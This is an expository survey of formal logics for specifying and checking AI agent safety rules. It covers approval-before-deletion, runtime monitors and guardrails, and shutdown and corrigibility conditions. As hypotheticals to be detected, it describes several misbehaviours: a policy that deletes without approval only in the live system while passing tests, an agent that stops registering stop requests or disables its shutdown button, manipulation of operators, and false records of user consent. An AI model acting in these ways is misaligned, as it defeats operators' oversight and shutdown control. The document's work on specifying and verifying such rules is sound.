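# Formal languages for stating what an AI agent would do in every situation it could face

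## Linear temporal logic and rules about a single run

A guarantee that an AI agent is safe is a claim about what the agent would do in every situation it could face, including many that never arise. Researchers can state such claims exactly in several formal languages, which differ in what they can express and in what they assume about the agent and its environment.

The simplest safety rules for an agent concern one run at a time. A run is one complete history of an agent placed in one environment, and each such placement is a deployment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the standard language for rules about single runs. Amir Pnueli proposed LTL in 1977 for verifying programs, and it is now the most common formal basis in research on checking language-model agents. The example here is the records agent, which can delete a record or halt, either in a test copy of a database or in the live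 system. Human operators may approve a deletion or request a stop.

### Writing the approval rule

An LTL formula starts from atoms, which are facts that are true or false at each step of a run. For the records agent, five are enough: del (the agent deletes the record), app (the operators approve), stop (they request a stop), halt (the agent halts) and live (the deployment is the live system). The grammar has two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until":

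φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Write (τ, n) ⊨ φ for "φ holds at step n of the run τ". The definition follows the grammar:

- (τ, n) ⊨ p when the atom p is true at step n;
- (τ, n) ⊨ ¬φ when φ does not hold at step n, and (τ, n) ⊨ φ ∨ ψ when at least one of the two does;
- (τ, n) ⊨ X φ when (τ, n+1) ⊨ φ;
- (τ, n) ⊨ φ U ψ when ψ holds at some step m ≥ n, and φ holds at every step from n up to but not including m.

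A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0 of the run. Three abbreviations cover most practical uses: F φ ("eventually") stands for true U φ, G φ ("always") for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ ("weak until") for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Runs in this definition are infinite, so if the agent halts, its run must continue with idle steps forever.

"No deletion before approval" then becomes

¬del W app

The formula uses weak until because with U instead, a run in which the operators never approve and the agent never deletes would count as a violation, since U requires the approval to arrive. Under this formula, one approval permits every later deletion. If each record needs its own approval, the designer writes one such formula per record and joins them with "and".

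A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after each history of observations and actions. Take three possible policies for the records agent, called A, B and C. In the test copy, all three delete only after approval. In the live deployment, A still deletes only after approval, B deletes without approval, and C never deletes. Suppose the operators approve at step 2 in both deployments.

| Policy | Test copy | Live system |
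|---|---|---|
| A | deletes at step 3: true | deletes at step 3: true |
| B | deletes at step 3: true | deletes at step 1: false |
| C | deletes at step 3: true | never deletes: true |

In B's live run, del is true at step 1 and app is false at steps 0 and 1, so neither half of the weak until holds. C's live run satisfies the formula because one half, G ¬del, holds. A policy passes in a deployment only if all its runs there satisfy the formula, whatever the operators do. By that standard, the only failure is B in the live deployment. But A and B produce the same runs in the test copy, so testing there can't distinguish them. LTL states the rule exactly, but checking whether the live system follows it still requires live runs or a model that generates them.

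### What a monitor can catch

A monitor that watches an agent at work only ever has a finite beginning of a run. Which rules it can enforce follows from a theorem that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider published in 1985: every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. (A safety property is one whose every violation shows after finitely many steps and cannot be undone. A liveness property is one that no finite beginning can rule out.)

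To prove this, let P be any set of runs, and let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be continued to a run in P. S is a safety property, since a run outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and every run with that beginning is also outside S. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside S. L is a liveness property, since every finite beginning can be continued to a run in L. If a beginning has no continuation in P, all its continuations are outside S and so in L. The runs in both S and L are exactly those in P.

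The strong until formula ¬del U app is equivalent to (¬del W app) ∧ F app, which combines a safety property with a liveness property. A monitor can enforce the safety part by blocking the first unapproved deletion, but it can never report a violation of the liveness part, because the approval might still come later. Similarly, an agent that ignores a stop request for a year has not yet violated the rule G(stop → F halt). Adding a deadline, as in G(stop → X halt) or a version that allows ten steps, makes the rule a safety property, so a monitor can detect a violation when the deadline passes.

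### Assumptions about the environment

An agent can follow the approval rule whatever the operators do, but a useful agent usually has a goal that depends on them. Let γ be F del ∧ (¬del W app), which holds if the record is eventually deleted, and only after approval. No policy can guarantee γ if the operators never approve, so the designer has to assume something about them. The designer usually writes this assumption as a formula ε and looks for a policy that guarantees the implication ε → γ.

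An implication is true whenever its left side is false. Suppose the designer describes a normal session as ε = F app ∧ G ¬halt, meaning that approval eventually arrives and the agent never halts. A policy that halts at step 0 makes ε false in every run, so it always satisfies ε → γ without ever deleting anything.

The repair in Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Planning under LTL Environment Specifications*, is to read an assumption as a description of environment strategies, where earlier work had read it as a filter on runs. A strategy fixes a party's next move after each history that the party can observe. Let τ(σ, e) be the run that an agent strategy σ and an environment strategy e produce together. The strategy e enforces ε if τ(σ′, e) ⊨ ε for every agent strategy σ′, so that the environment keeps ε true no matter what the agent does. Planning under the assumption then means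 finding a σ such that

τ(σ, e) ⊨ γ for every e that enforces ε.

A formula is a legitimate assumption only if at least one environment strategy enforces it. The session description above fails this test because no operator can prevent the agent from halting. F app alone passes because the operators can approve at step 5 whatever the agent does. Halting at once then gains the agent nothing, since the approval still comes and the record is still not deleted. Earlier writers on synthesis (the automatic construction of strategies from formulas) had already required assumptions to be enforceable. Aminof and colleagues explain this requirement as a consistency condition for strategies, analogous to requiring that at least one run satisfy a formula.

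The new definition is weaker than the old implication. Any strategy that guarantees ε → γ also achieves γ under the assumption ε, but the converse fails, as a one-step example shows. The environment chooses whether an atom f is true, and the agent then plays a or b. Let ε be f → a and γ be f → b. An environment that enforces ε must make f false, since otherwise the agent could play b and break ε. So γ holds whatever the agent does, and even an agent that always plays a succeeds under the assumption. But if the environment made f true, that agent would make ε true and γ false, which violates the implication. The implication is too strong here because it also covers environments that satisfy ε only with the agent's cooperation.

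Still, for a legitimate ε, one problem has a strategy exactly when the other does. A planner can therefore check that ε is enforceable, solve the implication with existing tools and use the answer. Both the check and the planning problem are 2EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case they take time doubly exponential in the length of the formulas, as ordinary LTL synthesis does.

The repair stops the agent from cheating by breaking the assumption, but it guarantees nothing when the environment breaks it. If the assumption is that approval arrives within ten steps, a policy could wait ten steps, find no approval, delete the record anyway, and still meet γ under that assumption, because every environment that enforces the assumption would have approved by then. The prohibition should therefore be kept outside the conditional, so that the agent must guarantee ¬del W app against every environment,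 and F del only under the assumption.

### Several agents, and who broke the rule

Operators and other software agents have goals and assumptions of their own. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis*, by Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (KR 2026), extends the approach to any fixed number of agents. They write from the viewpoint of a manager who assigns tasks but cannot inspect how each agent makes its decisions, which may well involve machine learning. The basic expression, Enforce_v(φ, Θ), denotes the set of strategies with which agent v secures φ, provided that every other agent uses a strategy from the set that Θ assigns to it. Those sets can also be written as Enforce expressions, so assumptions can nest. For example, v may assume that w pursues some goal while w assumes something about v. The assumptions may also be wrong, or contradict those of a third agent.

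The construction goes from strategies back to runs, using an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that some strategy in a given set could have produced. For an assumption Θ, Cns(Θ) is the set of runs obtained this way. A strategy then achieves a goal under Θ if and only if it guarantees "if the run is in Cns(Θ), the goal holds". This is the earlier implication with a new left side, which makes it exact for each strategy. In the one-step example, Cns(Θ) contains only runs that start with f false, so the agent that always plays action a passes.

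Aminof and colleagues use these automata to solve two problems that matter for oversight. The first, joint verification, is to check whether every run satisfies a global formula, whichever permitted strategies the agents choose. The second, which they call the guardrail problem, is to build an automaton that reads the history round by round and raises an alarm as soon as no permitted strategy of agent v could have produced it. Because the previous round raised no alarm, v's latest move caused the violation, and v is to blame even if the other agents also behaved badly. Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete, as are the problems of deciding whether a permitted strategy exists and of finding one, so nesting the assumptions does not increase the worst-case complexity. The result is purely theoretical, however, and a doubly exponential algorithm is unlikely to be practical for large systems.

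The guardrail covers only the safety part of a specification. If the records agent must eventually delete a record and halting is final, the alarm sounds when the agent halts without having deleted it, but never while the agent keeps running and putting off the deletion. The language also excludes circular definitions, in which each agent's permitted strategies depend on the other's. These definitions form a pair of equations that may have no solution, and trying to solve them by repeated substitution can oscillate forever.

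### Rules for language-model agents

Software for language-model agents mostly uses simpler methods related to these. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as a database query. A sequence of tool calls is a run, so temporal rules apply to it directly.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C on this idea. A developer writes rules with words such as Before, After, Forall and Exists, and the rules can refer to the arguments of calls, to earlier outputs and to the current state of the tools. The approval rule would be:

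Before(delete(record = r1), True, approve(record = r2), r1 == r2)

Kamath and colleagues place the language within first-order LTL (LTL with variables for data), without the "next" operator. A rule in the language can require that every call to delete follow some call to approve for the same record. Because of the variables, one formula covers all records, whereas plain LTL needs a separate formula for each.

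When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C appends it to the history, translates the history and the rules into first-order logic and passes the result to Z3, an automatic solver. Agent-C allows the call only if some continuation of the history could still satisfy the rules. Otherwise, it discards the call and has the language model generate another. It can resume from the function name with open-weight models, but has to prompt again from the start with models behind a commercial interface. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this enforces the safety part of the rules. Agent-C checks duties such as "close every file you open" when the agent tries to finish, and the session ends in an error state if any are outstanding. The theorem that whole executions comply covers only those that end without such an error.

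The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 115 tasks in retail and 50 for an airline. Kamath and colleagues added 17 adversarial cases to each domain, in which the simulated user tries to get something that the policy forbids. Agent-C's conformance was 100% throughout, as expected from a filter built from the same policy that defines conformance. Utility, the share of tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy, is more informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in retail and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. For the smaller Qwen3-32B it roughly doubled in retail, from 25.5% to 53.3%. The filter also reduced the share of adversarial retail cases in which Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request from 29.4% to zero. On the ordinary airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, however, a rival rule system called AgentSpec reached a utility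 of 38.7%, against Agent-C's 35.8%. Agent-C was also slower, taking about 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333 without restrictions.

Such a guarantee covers only what the history records. Some policies require the user's explicit consent, so the researchers gave the agent an extra tool, action_confirmed, which records the consent in the history. A Before rule can then require this call to come before a purchase or a cancellation. But the rule checks only the order of the calls, so a language model that recorded consent the user never gave would still satisfy the formula.

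*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to evaluate simulated household robots rather than control them. A typical rule is that a stove, once on, is eventually turned off. *SENTINEL* tests an agent at three levels. First, it has the language model translate safety rules from English into LTL, and uses automata to check whether the resulting formula is logically equivalent to a reference formula. Second, it checks the agent's high-level plan against the LTL rules. Third, it executes several sampled action sequences per task, merges them into a tree and checks the tree with a branching-time logic, which can also express what remains possible from a given state.

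In a revised version of the paper, the share of translations that were equivalent formulas ranged from 84.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 82.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reached 76.4% and 71.4%, so greater general capability did not bring better translation here. In the simulator VirtualHome, 86.9% of GPT-5.5's plans were both safe and successful. In another simulator, AI2-THOR, which tested executed action sequences, the rate was 51.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. Because the simulators differ, these results don't cleanly measure the drop from planning to execution. A drop is plausible, though, because the arm can set a phone down beside the water even when the plan's steps are in the right order.

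Zhan and colleagues also compared the formal checker with a language model judge, using Claude Opus 4.7 as both agent and judge. The judge missed nearly 83% of the unsafe action sequences. When the agent could revise its behaviour after feedback, the checker's counterexamples raised the safety rate by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% for the judge's comments, while task success improved about equally. This is decent evidence for using exact rules rather than a model's impressions. However, Zhan and colleagues state that the checker can't guarantee an agent is safe, because it examines only sampled runs and the sample may miss an unsafe one.

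*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. Thirteen of them use temporal logic as their formal basis, about four use automata or graphs, another four use theorem proving, one uses probabilistic methods, and nine rely on heuristics such as language-model judges. The count of 13 is a little high, because three of those studies translate English into temporal logic with no agent involved, and the review's own raters later judged that they fell outside its criteria.

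The review identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into PDDL, a language for describing planning problems, had the correct meaning. Because these translations were not into LTL, the figure does not contradict SENTINEL's higher rates. Kamath and colleagues found that rules Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the English retail policy gave the same conformance and utility as their hand-written ones, though they tested this in one domain with one small agent. Both approaches carry the risk that a translation is wrong, since a checker will enforce the formula it is given even if that formula misstates the intended rule.

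Dantas and colleagues also describe a "verifier tax", for which the evidence is a single τ-bench study. In that study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Agent-C's results on the same family of tasks suggest the opposite. A likely reason is that Agent-C covers the whole written policy and has the language model try again after a refusal, but nobody seems to have compared the two set-ups directly. The survey rates the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as "Very Low", its lowest grade.

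### Two things LTL cannot express

Suppose a rule requires an integrity check p at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and allows anything at odd steps. An automaton with two states can check whether a run follows this rule, but no LTL formula can express it.

To see why, let τₖ be the run in which p is true everywhere except at step k. We show by induction that a formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on all runs τₖ with k > n. This holds for atoms, because step 0 is the same in all these runs, and "not" and "or" preserve it. Moving one step along τₖ gives τₖ₋₁, so X φ has the same value on τₖ as φ has on τₖ₋₁, and the claim applies to φ because it has one X fewer. The formula φ U ψ holds now exactly if ψ holds now, or φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. By induction, φ and ψ each have a constant value on all τₖ with k > n. If ψ is true on them, so is φ U ψ. If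 both are false, φ U ψ is false. If only φ is true, φ U ψ has the same value on τₖ as on τₖ₋₁, and so on down to k = n + 1. But "p at every even step" is true on τₖ when k is odd and false when k is even, however large k is, so no formula can express it.

This limit is easy to work around. The designer can add a clock atom, which alternates between true and false, and require p whenever that atom is true. Alternatively, the designer can switch to linear dynamic logic, which puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. The 2019 results on assumptions also hold unchanged for this logic.

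The other limit is more fundamental because it applies to every language whose formulas are true or false of one run at a time. No such language can state that a policy treats an approval the same way in the test copy and in the live system. Suppose some formula φ held of all the runs of a policy exactly when the policy was consistent in this way. A policy that deletes after an approval in both systems is consistent, so its test run and its live run both satisfy φ. A policy that deletes in neither system is also consistent, so its two runs satisfy φ too. Policy C deletes in the test copy but not in the live system, so it shares its test run with the first policy and its live run with the second. Both of its runs therefore satisfy φ, even though C is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption about φ. A rule that distinguishes C from A has to be true or false of a set of runs taken together.

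## Branching time, strategies and agency

The runs that a system can produce from a given state form a tree, which branches wherever the agent or its environment has more than one option. Branching-time logics evaluate formulas on this tree, so a formula can describe what the agent can still do, even if it never does it. This is useful for statements about shutdown, because the concern is usually about a stop button that nobody has pressed yet.

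### Whether the agent can still halt

Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced computation tree logic (CTL) in 1981. A model for it has states, transitions between them and a list of the atoms that are true at each state, and every state has at least one successor. CTL puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator: A for "on every run from this state" and E for "on some run from this state". Its grammar is

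φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | EX φ | EG φ | E[φ U φ]

AX φ abbreviates ¬EX ¬φ. EF φ abbreviates E[true U φ] and holds at a state if some run from it reaches a state where φ holds. AG φ abbreviates ¬EF ¬φ, so φ must hold at every reachable state. The formula AG EF halt means that from every reachable state, the agent can still reach a halted state.

Take a variant of the records agent with four states. In w it works normally, in r it has registered a stop request, in h it has halted, and in d it keeps working but no longer registers requests. The transitions are

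w → w, w → r, w → d, r → h, h → h, d → d

The atom reg is true only at r, and halt only at h. The LTL rule G(reg → F halt), "after every registered stop, the agent eventually halts", holds on every run from w, because runs through r go on to h and reg is never true on any other run. But AG EF halt fails, because the agent can move from w to d, and it never leaves d.

A program can check the branching formula by working backwards from h. It marks h, then every state with a transition into a marked state, which adds r and w. No transition leads from d to a marked state, so d stays unmarked. Since the agent can reach d, the formula is false. The same kind of marking works for every CTL formula, one subformula at a time, and the running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. The known algorithms for LTL take time exponential in the length of the formula.

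A designer can catch d in LTL by replacing the atom reg with stop (the operators request a stop), but only if the operators can still make requests while the agent is in d. The rule G(stop → F halt) fails if they make such a request. If entering d also cuts the channel for requests, no run contains one, and the rule holds.

No other LTL formula expresses AG EF halt either. A model satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, so deleting transitions, which only removes runs, cannot make a true formula false. Removing d from the example leaves w → w, w → r, r → h and h → h. AG EF halt is true of this model. Deleting the transition w → r leaves an agent that works forever, and AG EF halt becomes false. An LTL formula equivalent to AG EF halt would have to be true before this deletion and false after it, which is impossible.

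CTL cannot express some properties that LTL can, such as F G ¬del, which says that on every run the agent eventually stops deleting for good. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG ¬del, is stricter because it requires every run to reach a state after which deletion is impossible. CTL* allows path quantifiers anywhere in a formula and contains both LTL and CTL.

CTL can also partly compare deployments. Suppose a model has a root state with one branch into the test copy and one into the live system. The formula EF(¬live ∧ del) → EF(live ∧ del) means that if the agent deletes in some test run, it also deletes in some live run. This is true of policies A and B and false of C. But the formula compares only whether a deletion ever happens. CTL cannot match a test run with the live run in which the operators do the same things, because it cannot refer to one run while describing another.

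### Equal runs, different choices

Two processes can have the same runs but differ in what the agent can do at a given point. In process P, the operators approve, and the agent can then either delete or halt. In process Q, approval leads either to a state where the agent can only delete or to one where it can only halt. Both processes have the same two runs, "approve, delete" and "approve, halt". LTL therefore can't distinguish them, but the CTL formula AX EX halt (after any first step, halting is possible next) is true of P and false of Q.

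Bisimulation makes the difference precise. A relation R between states is a bisimulation if, whenever s R t,

- s and t make the same atoms true;
- for every step s → s′ with some action, there is a step t → t′ with the same action such that s′ R t′;
- for every step t → t′, there is a matching step s → s′ in the same sense.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. P and Q are not bisimilar. Q can take the approval step into its delete-only state, and P can match this only with its single approval step, after which P can halt and Q cannot.

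In 1980, Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner proved that if every state has finitely many successors, two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of a modal logic. The logic has formulas ⟨a⟩φ, which mean "some step with action a leads to a state where φ holds". Induction on formulas shows that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. For the converse, suppose that s and t satisfy the same formulas and that s has an a-step to s′. Let t₁, …, tₙ be the states that t can reach by an a-step, and suppose that none of them satisfies the same formulas as s′. Then for each tᵢ, some formula φᵢ is true at s′ and false at tᵢ, so ⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) is true at s and false at t, a contradiction. The relation "satisfies the same formulas" is therefore itself a bisimulation. CTL and CTL* can't distinguish bisimilar states either.

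Policies A and B are bisimilar in the test copy, so changing from LTL to CTL doesn't remove the need for a model of the live system. The theorem also means that two agents with the same options at every point satisfy the same formulas, even if they work differently inside. A designer who wants a rule about an agent's intentions or reasoning has to add atoms for them and find a way to tell when those atoms are true.

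### Who can make the agent halt

EF halt can be true even if the operators have no control over whether the agent halts. Suppose the agent can either halt or go back to work in state r. Without d, AG EF halt still holds, but only because the agent might choose to halt.

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced in 1997, replaces the quantifiers over runs with quantifiers over strategies. Its models are games. At each state every party picks a move, and the moves together determine the next state. For a group of parties K, the formula ⟨⟨K⟩⟩ψ holds at a state if the members of K have strategies such that every run in which they follow them satisfies ψ, whatever the others do. "The operators have a strategy to make the agent halt" becomes

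⟨⟨ops⟩⟩ F halt

In the example this is false at w, because the agent can go back to work after every request. The formula AG ⟨⟨ops⟩⟩ F halt requires it to hold at every reachable state. ATL can express this formula because A is the special case ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, where the coalition is empty.

Treating the agent as an opponent makes this a guarantee against every policy the agent could follow. If the designer knows the agent's policy, they can instead model its moves as part of the environment, and the formula then concerns only that policy. The guarantee against every policy is much harder to obtain, and it can fail even when the agent has no way to ensure that it keeps running. Suppose that in each round the agent listens on one of two ports while the operators send a request to one of them, and the agent halts if the ports match. The operators cannot guarantee a halt, because for every fixed plan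 they follow there is a run in which the ports never match. The agent cannot guarantee that it keeps running either, since every fixed plan it follows has a run in which they do match.

Whether a formula is true can also depend on what the operators see. Suppose the agent starts in one of two modes, and there are two stop codes, x and y. Code x halts the agent in mode 1 and code y halts it in mode 2, while the wrong code puts it in a permanent locked state. Operators who can see the mode can send the matching code, so ⟨⟨ops⟩⟩ F halt is true in both modes. If their screen shows only "working" in either mode, they have to send the same code first in both, and that code locks the agent in one of them.

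Under imperfect information, a strategy must prescribe the same move after any two histories that look the same to the party using it. Definitions differ on which states the strategy must succeed from. A weak definition requires success only from the actual state, so the operators still count as able to halt an agent in mode 1, because "send x" happens to work there. A strong definition requires success from every state the operators consider possible, so they don't count as able to halt the agent. The strong definition is the relevant one for shutdown, since operators who don't know which code to send can't rely on having one that works.

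Hidden information also changes the cost of checking.

| What the operators see and remember | Checking an ATL formula on a finite model |
|---|---|
| Everything | complete for polynomial time |
| Part of the state, with no memory | Δ₂ᴾ-complete (polynomial time with an oracle for NP) |
| Part of the state, with full memory, one operator, one reachability goal | EXPTIME-complete |
| Part of the state, with full memory, several operators with different views | undecidable |

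The undecidable case arises in ordinary settings, since operators on a team often see different screens and can't share everything in time. The proof builds a game that the operators can win only by producing the steps of a Turing machine's computation, and their different views make it possible to check one operator's steps against the other's. Even with full information, the extension ATL*, which allows any LTL formula after the strategy quantifier, is 2EXPTIME-complete, like LTL synthesis.

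In ATL, a strategy applies only to the formula behind its quantifier, so "the operators can halt A" and "the operators can halt B" can both be true even if each policy requires a different stop procedure. Strategy logic, from Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman (2010), has variables for strategies, so a formula can require a single stop procedure that works against both policies. However, no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the time needed to check its formulas.

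### Seeing to it that

Responsibility depends on which of its options an agent takes, and ATL does not describe that choice. STIT logic, named for "sees to it that", does. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu gave it its standard form in 2001. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a version that starts from a tree of moments. At each moment m, the runs through m fall into disjoint sets called agent i's choice cells, one for each action open to i. The agent picks a cell by acting, and chance and the other agents determine which run in that cell occurs. The formula [i]φ holds at m on a run h if φ holds at m on every run in the same cell as h.

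This definition also credits the agent with whatever was going to happen anyway. A stricter "deliberative" operator, written [i dstit]φ, further requires that φ be false on some other run through m.

The cells must meet two conditions. First, if two runs stay together until a later moment, no agent can choose between them now. Second, agents must be independent, meaning that every combination of their choices at a moment contains at least one run. So if the operators can request a shutdown at a moment, nothing the agent does at that moment can rule the request out. Disabling the shutdown button can only remove the operators' choices at later moments.

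John Horty's work of 2001 added obligations by giving each run a value. Action K′ dominates action K if, for every combination of choices by the others, every run under K′ is at least as good as every run under K, and the same does not hold with K and K′ exchanged. When the agent has finitely many actions, it ought to see to it that φ exactly when every undominated action guarantees φ. Suppose the records agent and the operators choose at the same time, with these values:

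| | Operators approve | Operators request a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 2 | −10 |
| Wait | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupt the record | 0 | −12 |

Both deleting and waiting dominate corrupting the record, and neither dominates the other. So the agent ought to see to it that the record stays uncorrupted, but neither deleting nor waiting is itself a duty. Makarova and Abbas use a variant in which the best actions are those with the highest expected value. If the operators approve with probability 0.95, deleting is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 and waiting is worth 1, so the agent ought to delete. If the probability is 0.9, deleting is worth 0.8, so the agent ought to wait. The agent's duty therefore depends on the designer's numbers, including an estimate of what the operators will do.

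*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm for Horty's logic at a single moment that returns either a proof of a formula or a counter-model. It can work out an agent's duties from given facts and norms, check a planned choice against them, and test whether the agent can fulfil all its duties together. The proof or counter-model shows the reason for the answer. Even without obligations, though, deciding STIT formulas is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for several.

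Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, add "next" and "until", and prove that the resulting logic is decidable. Their motivation is legal. They want to express a power to change someone's duties, and approval by the operators is such a power. Writing Poss φ for "some run through this moment satisfies φ", and O for the agent's "ought", the formula is

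Poss [ops] X ¬O [agent] ¬del

It means that the operators can see to it that, at the next step, the agent no longer has a duty not to delete. In Rong and Ding's models, an agent's duties at a moment can't depend on what others do at that same moment. A duty to halt therefore can't begin until the step after the request, as in the LTL rule G(stop → X halt).

### Maximising reward under a constraint

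Makarova and Abbas want a learning agent that pursues its task within such duties. They use a Markov decision process, in which the state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next state, and each state has a reward. The constraint is written in PCTL, a version of CTL with probability bounds in place of A and E. For example, P≥0.9(F goal) holds at a state if runs from that state reach the goal with probability at least 0.9. The problem is to find a policy that maximises expected discounted reward among those that satisfy the constraint from the initial state.

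Their algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint. It goes through the states one by one and computes, for each available action, the probability of satisfying the path formula if the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy. It discards actions whose probability falls below the bound and switches to the best remaining one if that raises the expected reward. This process provably ends in a policy that satisfies the constraint and that no permitted change at a single state can improve, though it may be far from the best permitted policy.

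The proof has a gap, because the printed algorithm checks the probability of reaching the goal from the state where it changes the action, while the constraint applies to the probability from the initial state. Suppose the constraint requires a probability of at least 0.4, the initial state leads to a state s with probability 0.4 and otherwise to a dead end, and the current action at s always reaches the goal. The algorithm may switch s to an action with a higher reward that reaches the goal half the time, since 0.5 exceeds 0.4. The probability from the initial state then drops to 0.2, which violates the constraint. Rechecking the probability from the initial state before each change would fix this, and the rest of the proof would hold.

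Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small processes, with four and six states, where they could find the true optimum by trying every policy. The algorithm found the optimum for both formulas they tried on the smaller process, but stopped at a worse policy both times on the larger one. Occasional random actions helped, but for the formula "avoid the hazard until reaching the goal", even with the best setting the algorithm found the optimum in only 42 of 100 runs. Makarova and Abbas note that neither the theorem nor its proof uses the STIT logic of obligation, which serves to explain why satisfying the constraint counts as doing one's duty.

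### What rewards cannot express

Separating the task from the constraint would be unnecessary if one reward function could encode both. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines when this is possible for an ordinary reward R(s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies. This is more demanding than requiring only that the desired policy be optimal, which some reward can achieve for any deterministic policy in a fixed environment. They justify the stricter standard by noting that training rarely finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

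Skalse and Abate use the term "modal task" for instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". A modal reward R◇(s, a, τ) may depend on the transition function τ, which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action. It can therefore penalise a state because of what the agent could no longer do from there. They prove that for any modal reward, each environment has an ordinary reward that produces the same ranking, but no single ordinary reward does so in all environments unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on τ never affects the ranking.

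For a fixed environment, the proof only requires filling in τ. The negative half follows from the definition of "vacuous". The task of keeping the ability to halt is not vacuous. Suppose the agent can work on server a or on server b. In one environment its halt action takes effect only on a, and in the other only on b. One policy works on a forever and another works on b forever, and neither uses the halt action. Each policy produces the same run in both environments, so an ordinary reward gives it the same total in both and ranks the two policies the same way. But a modal reward that penalises states from which the agent cannot halt ranks them in opposite orders in the two environments.

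A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which halting is possible and penalise the rest. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for unknown environments. Consistent with the deletion proof above, they say that CTL can express many modal statements, whereas LTL can describe only what actually occurs.

They find similar limits for other tasks. If a task combines several rewards, a single reward can reproduce its ranking of policies only if it is a weighted sum of them. This excludes strict priorities such as "safety first, then usefulness", apart from degenerate cases. With any finite weight on safety, a policy that takes a tiny risk for a large gain in usefulness scores higher than a perfectly safe one. A single reward also cannot express standard forms of risk aversion, at least when the discount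 factor is 0.5 or more.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives, including ordinary rewards and LTL. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Neither ordinary rewards nor LTL is at least as expressive as the other. An LTL formula is only true or false of a run, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. But under LTL, a slight change in a policy can make its value jump suddenly, which can't happen under ordinary rewards.

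Neither CTL nor modal rewards is among the 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare. Their definition lets the designer choose a new specification for each environment, so modal rewards would be exactly as expressive as ordinary ones. Skalse and Abate's proof of inexpressibility instead concerns a single specification that keeps its meaning when the environment changes, which a guarantee over many deployments needs. The comparison also shows that if two policies differ only in states that neither ever visits, almost every formalism on the list must rank them equally. The exceptions are the two most abstract, which assign a number to each policy or rank the policies directly.

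### Which shutdown condition needs which logic

Published definitions of a shutdownable agent are a practical test for these languages. The usual starting point is *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015). Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists four requirements from it: the agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter or stop it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as it evolves. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases five narrower ones, including that any successors the agent builds also obey. Elliott Thornley (2024) asks that the agent shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

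| Condition | Formalisation | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Halt when asked | G(stop → X halt) | LTL |
| Repair broken safety measures | G(broken → F repaired) | LTL |
| Preserve the operators' ability to stop the agent | AG ⟨⟨ops⟩⟩ F halt | ATL |
| Do not prevent requests | ¬[agent dstit] F ¬Poss stop, at every moment | STIT with time |
| Build only successors that obey | "every agent that this one creates …" | a logic with quantifiers over agents |
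| Otherwise pursue goals competently | highest reward among permitted policies | constrained optimisation |

The formula for preventing requests uses the deliberative operator so that a power cut, which removes the button whatever the agent does, doesn't count against the agent. The formula covers only complete and successful prevention. Thornley's condition is broader. In his model, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability g, or it can act to lower that probability to f or raise it to h. As long as f is above zero, a request remains possible, so the STIT formula still holds even when the agent lowers the probability. It also holds when an agent talks the operators out of pressing the button. To express that the agent lowered the probability, a language has to compare the action taken with leaving the button alone.

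ATL and STIT fix the list of agents in advance. To state the condition on successors, a designer therefore has to include every possible successor in the model from the start or move to a richer logic.

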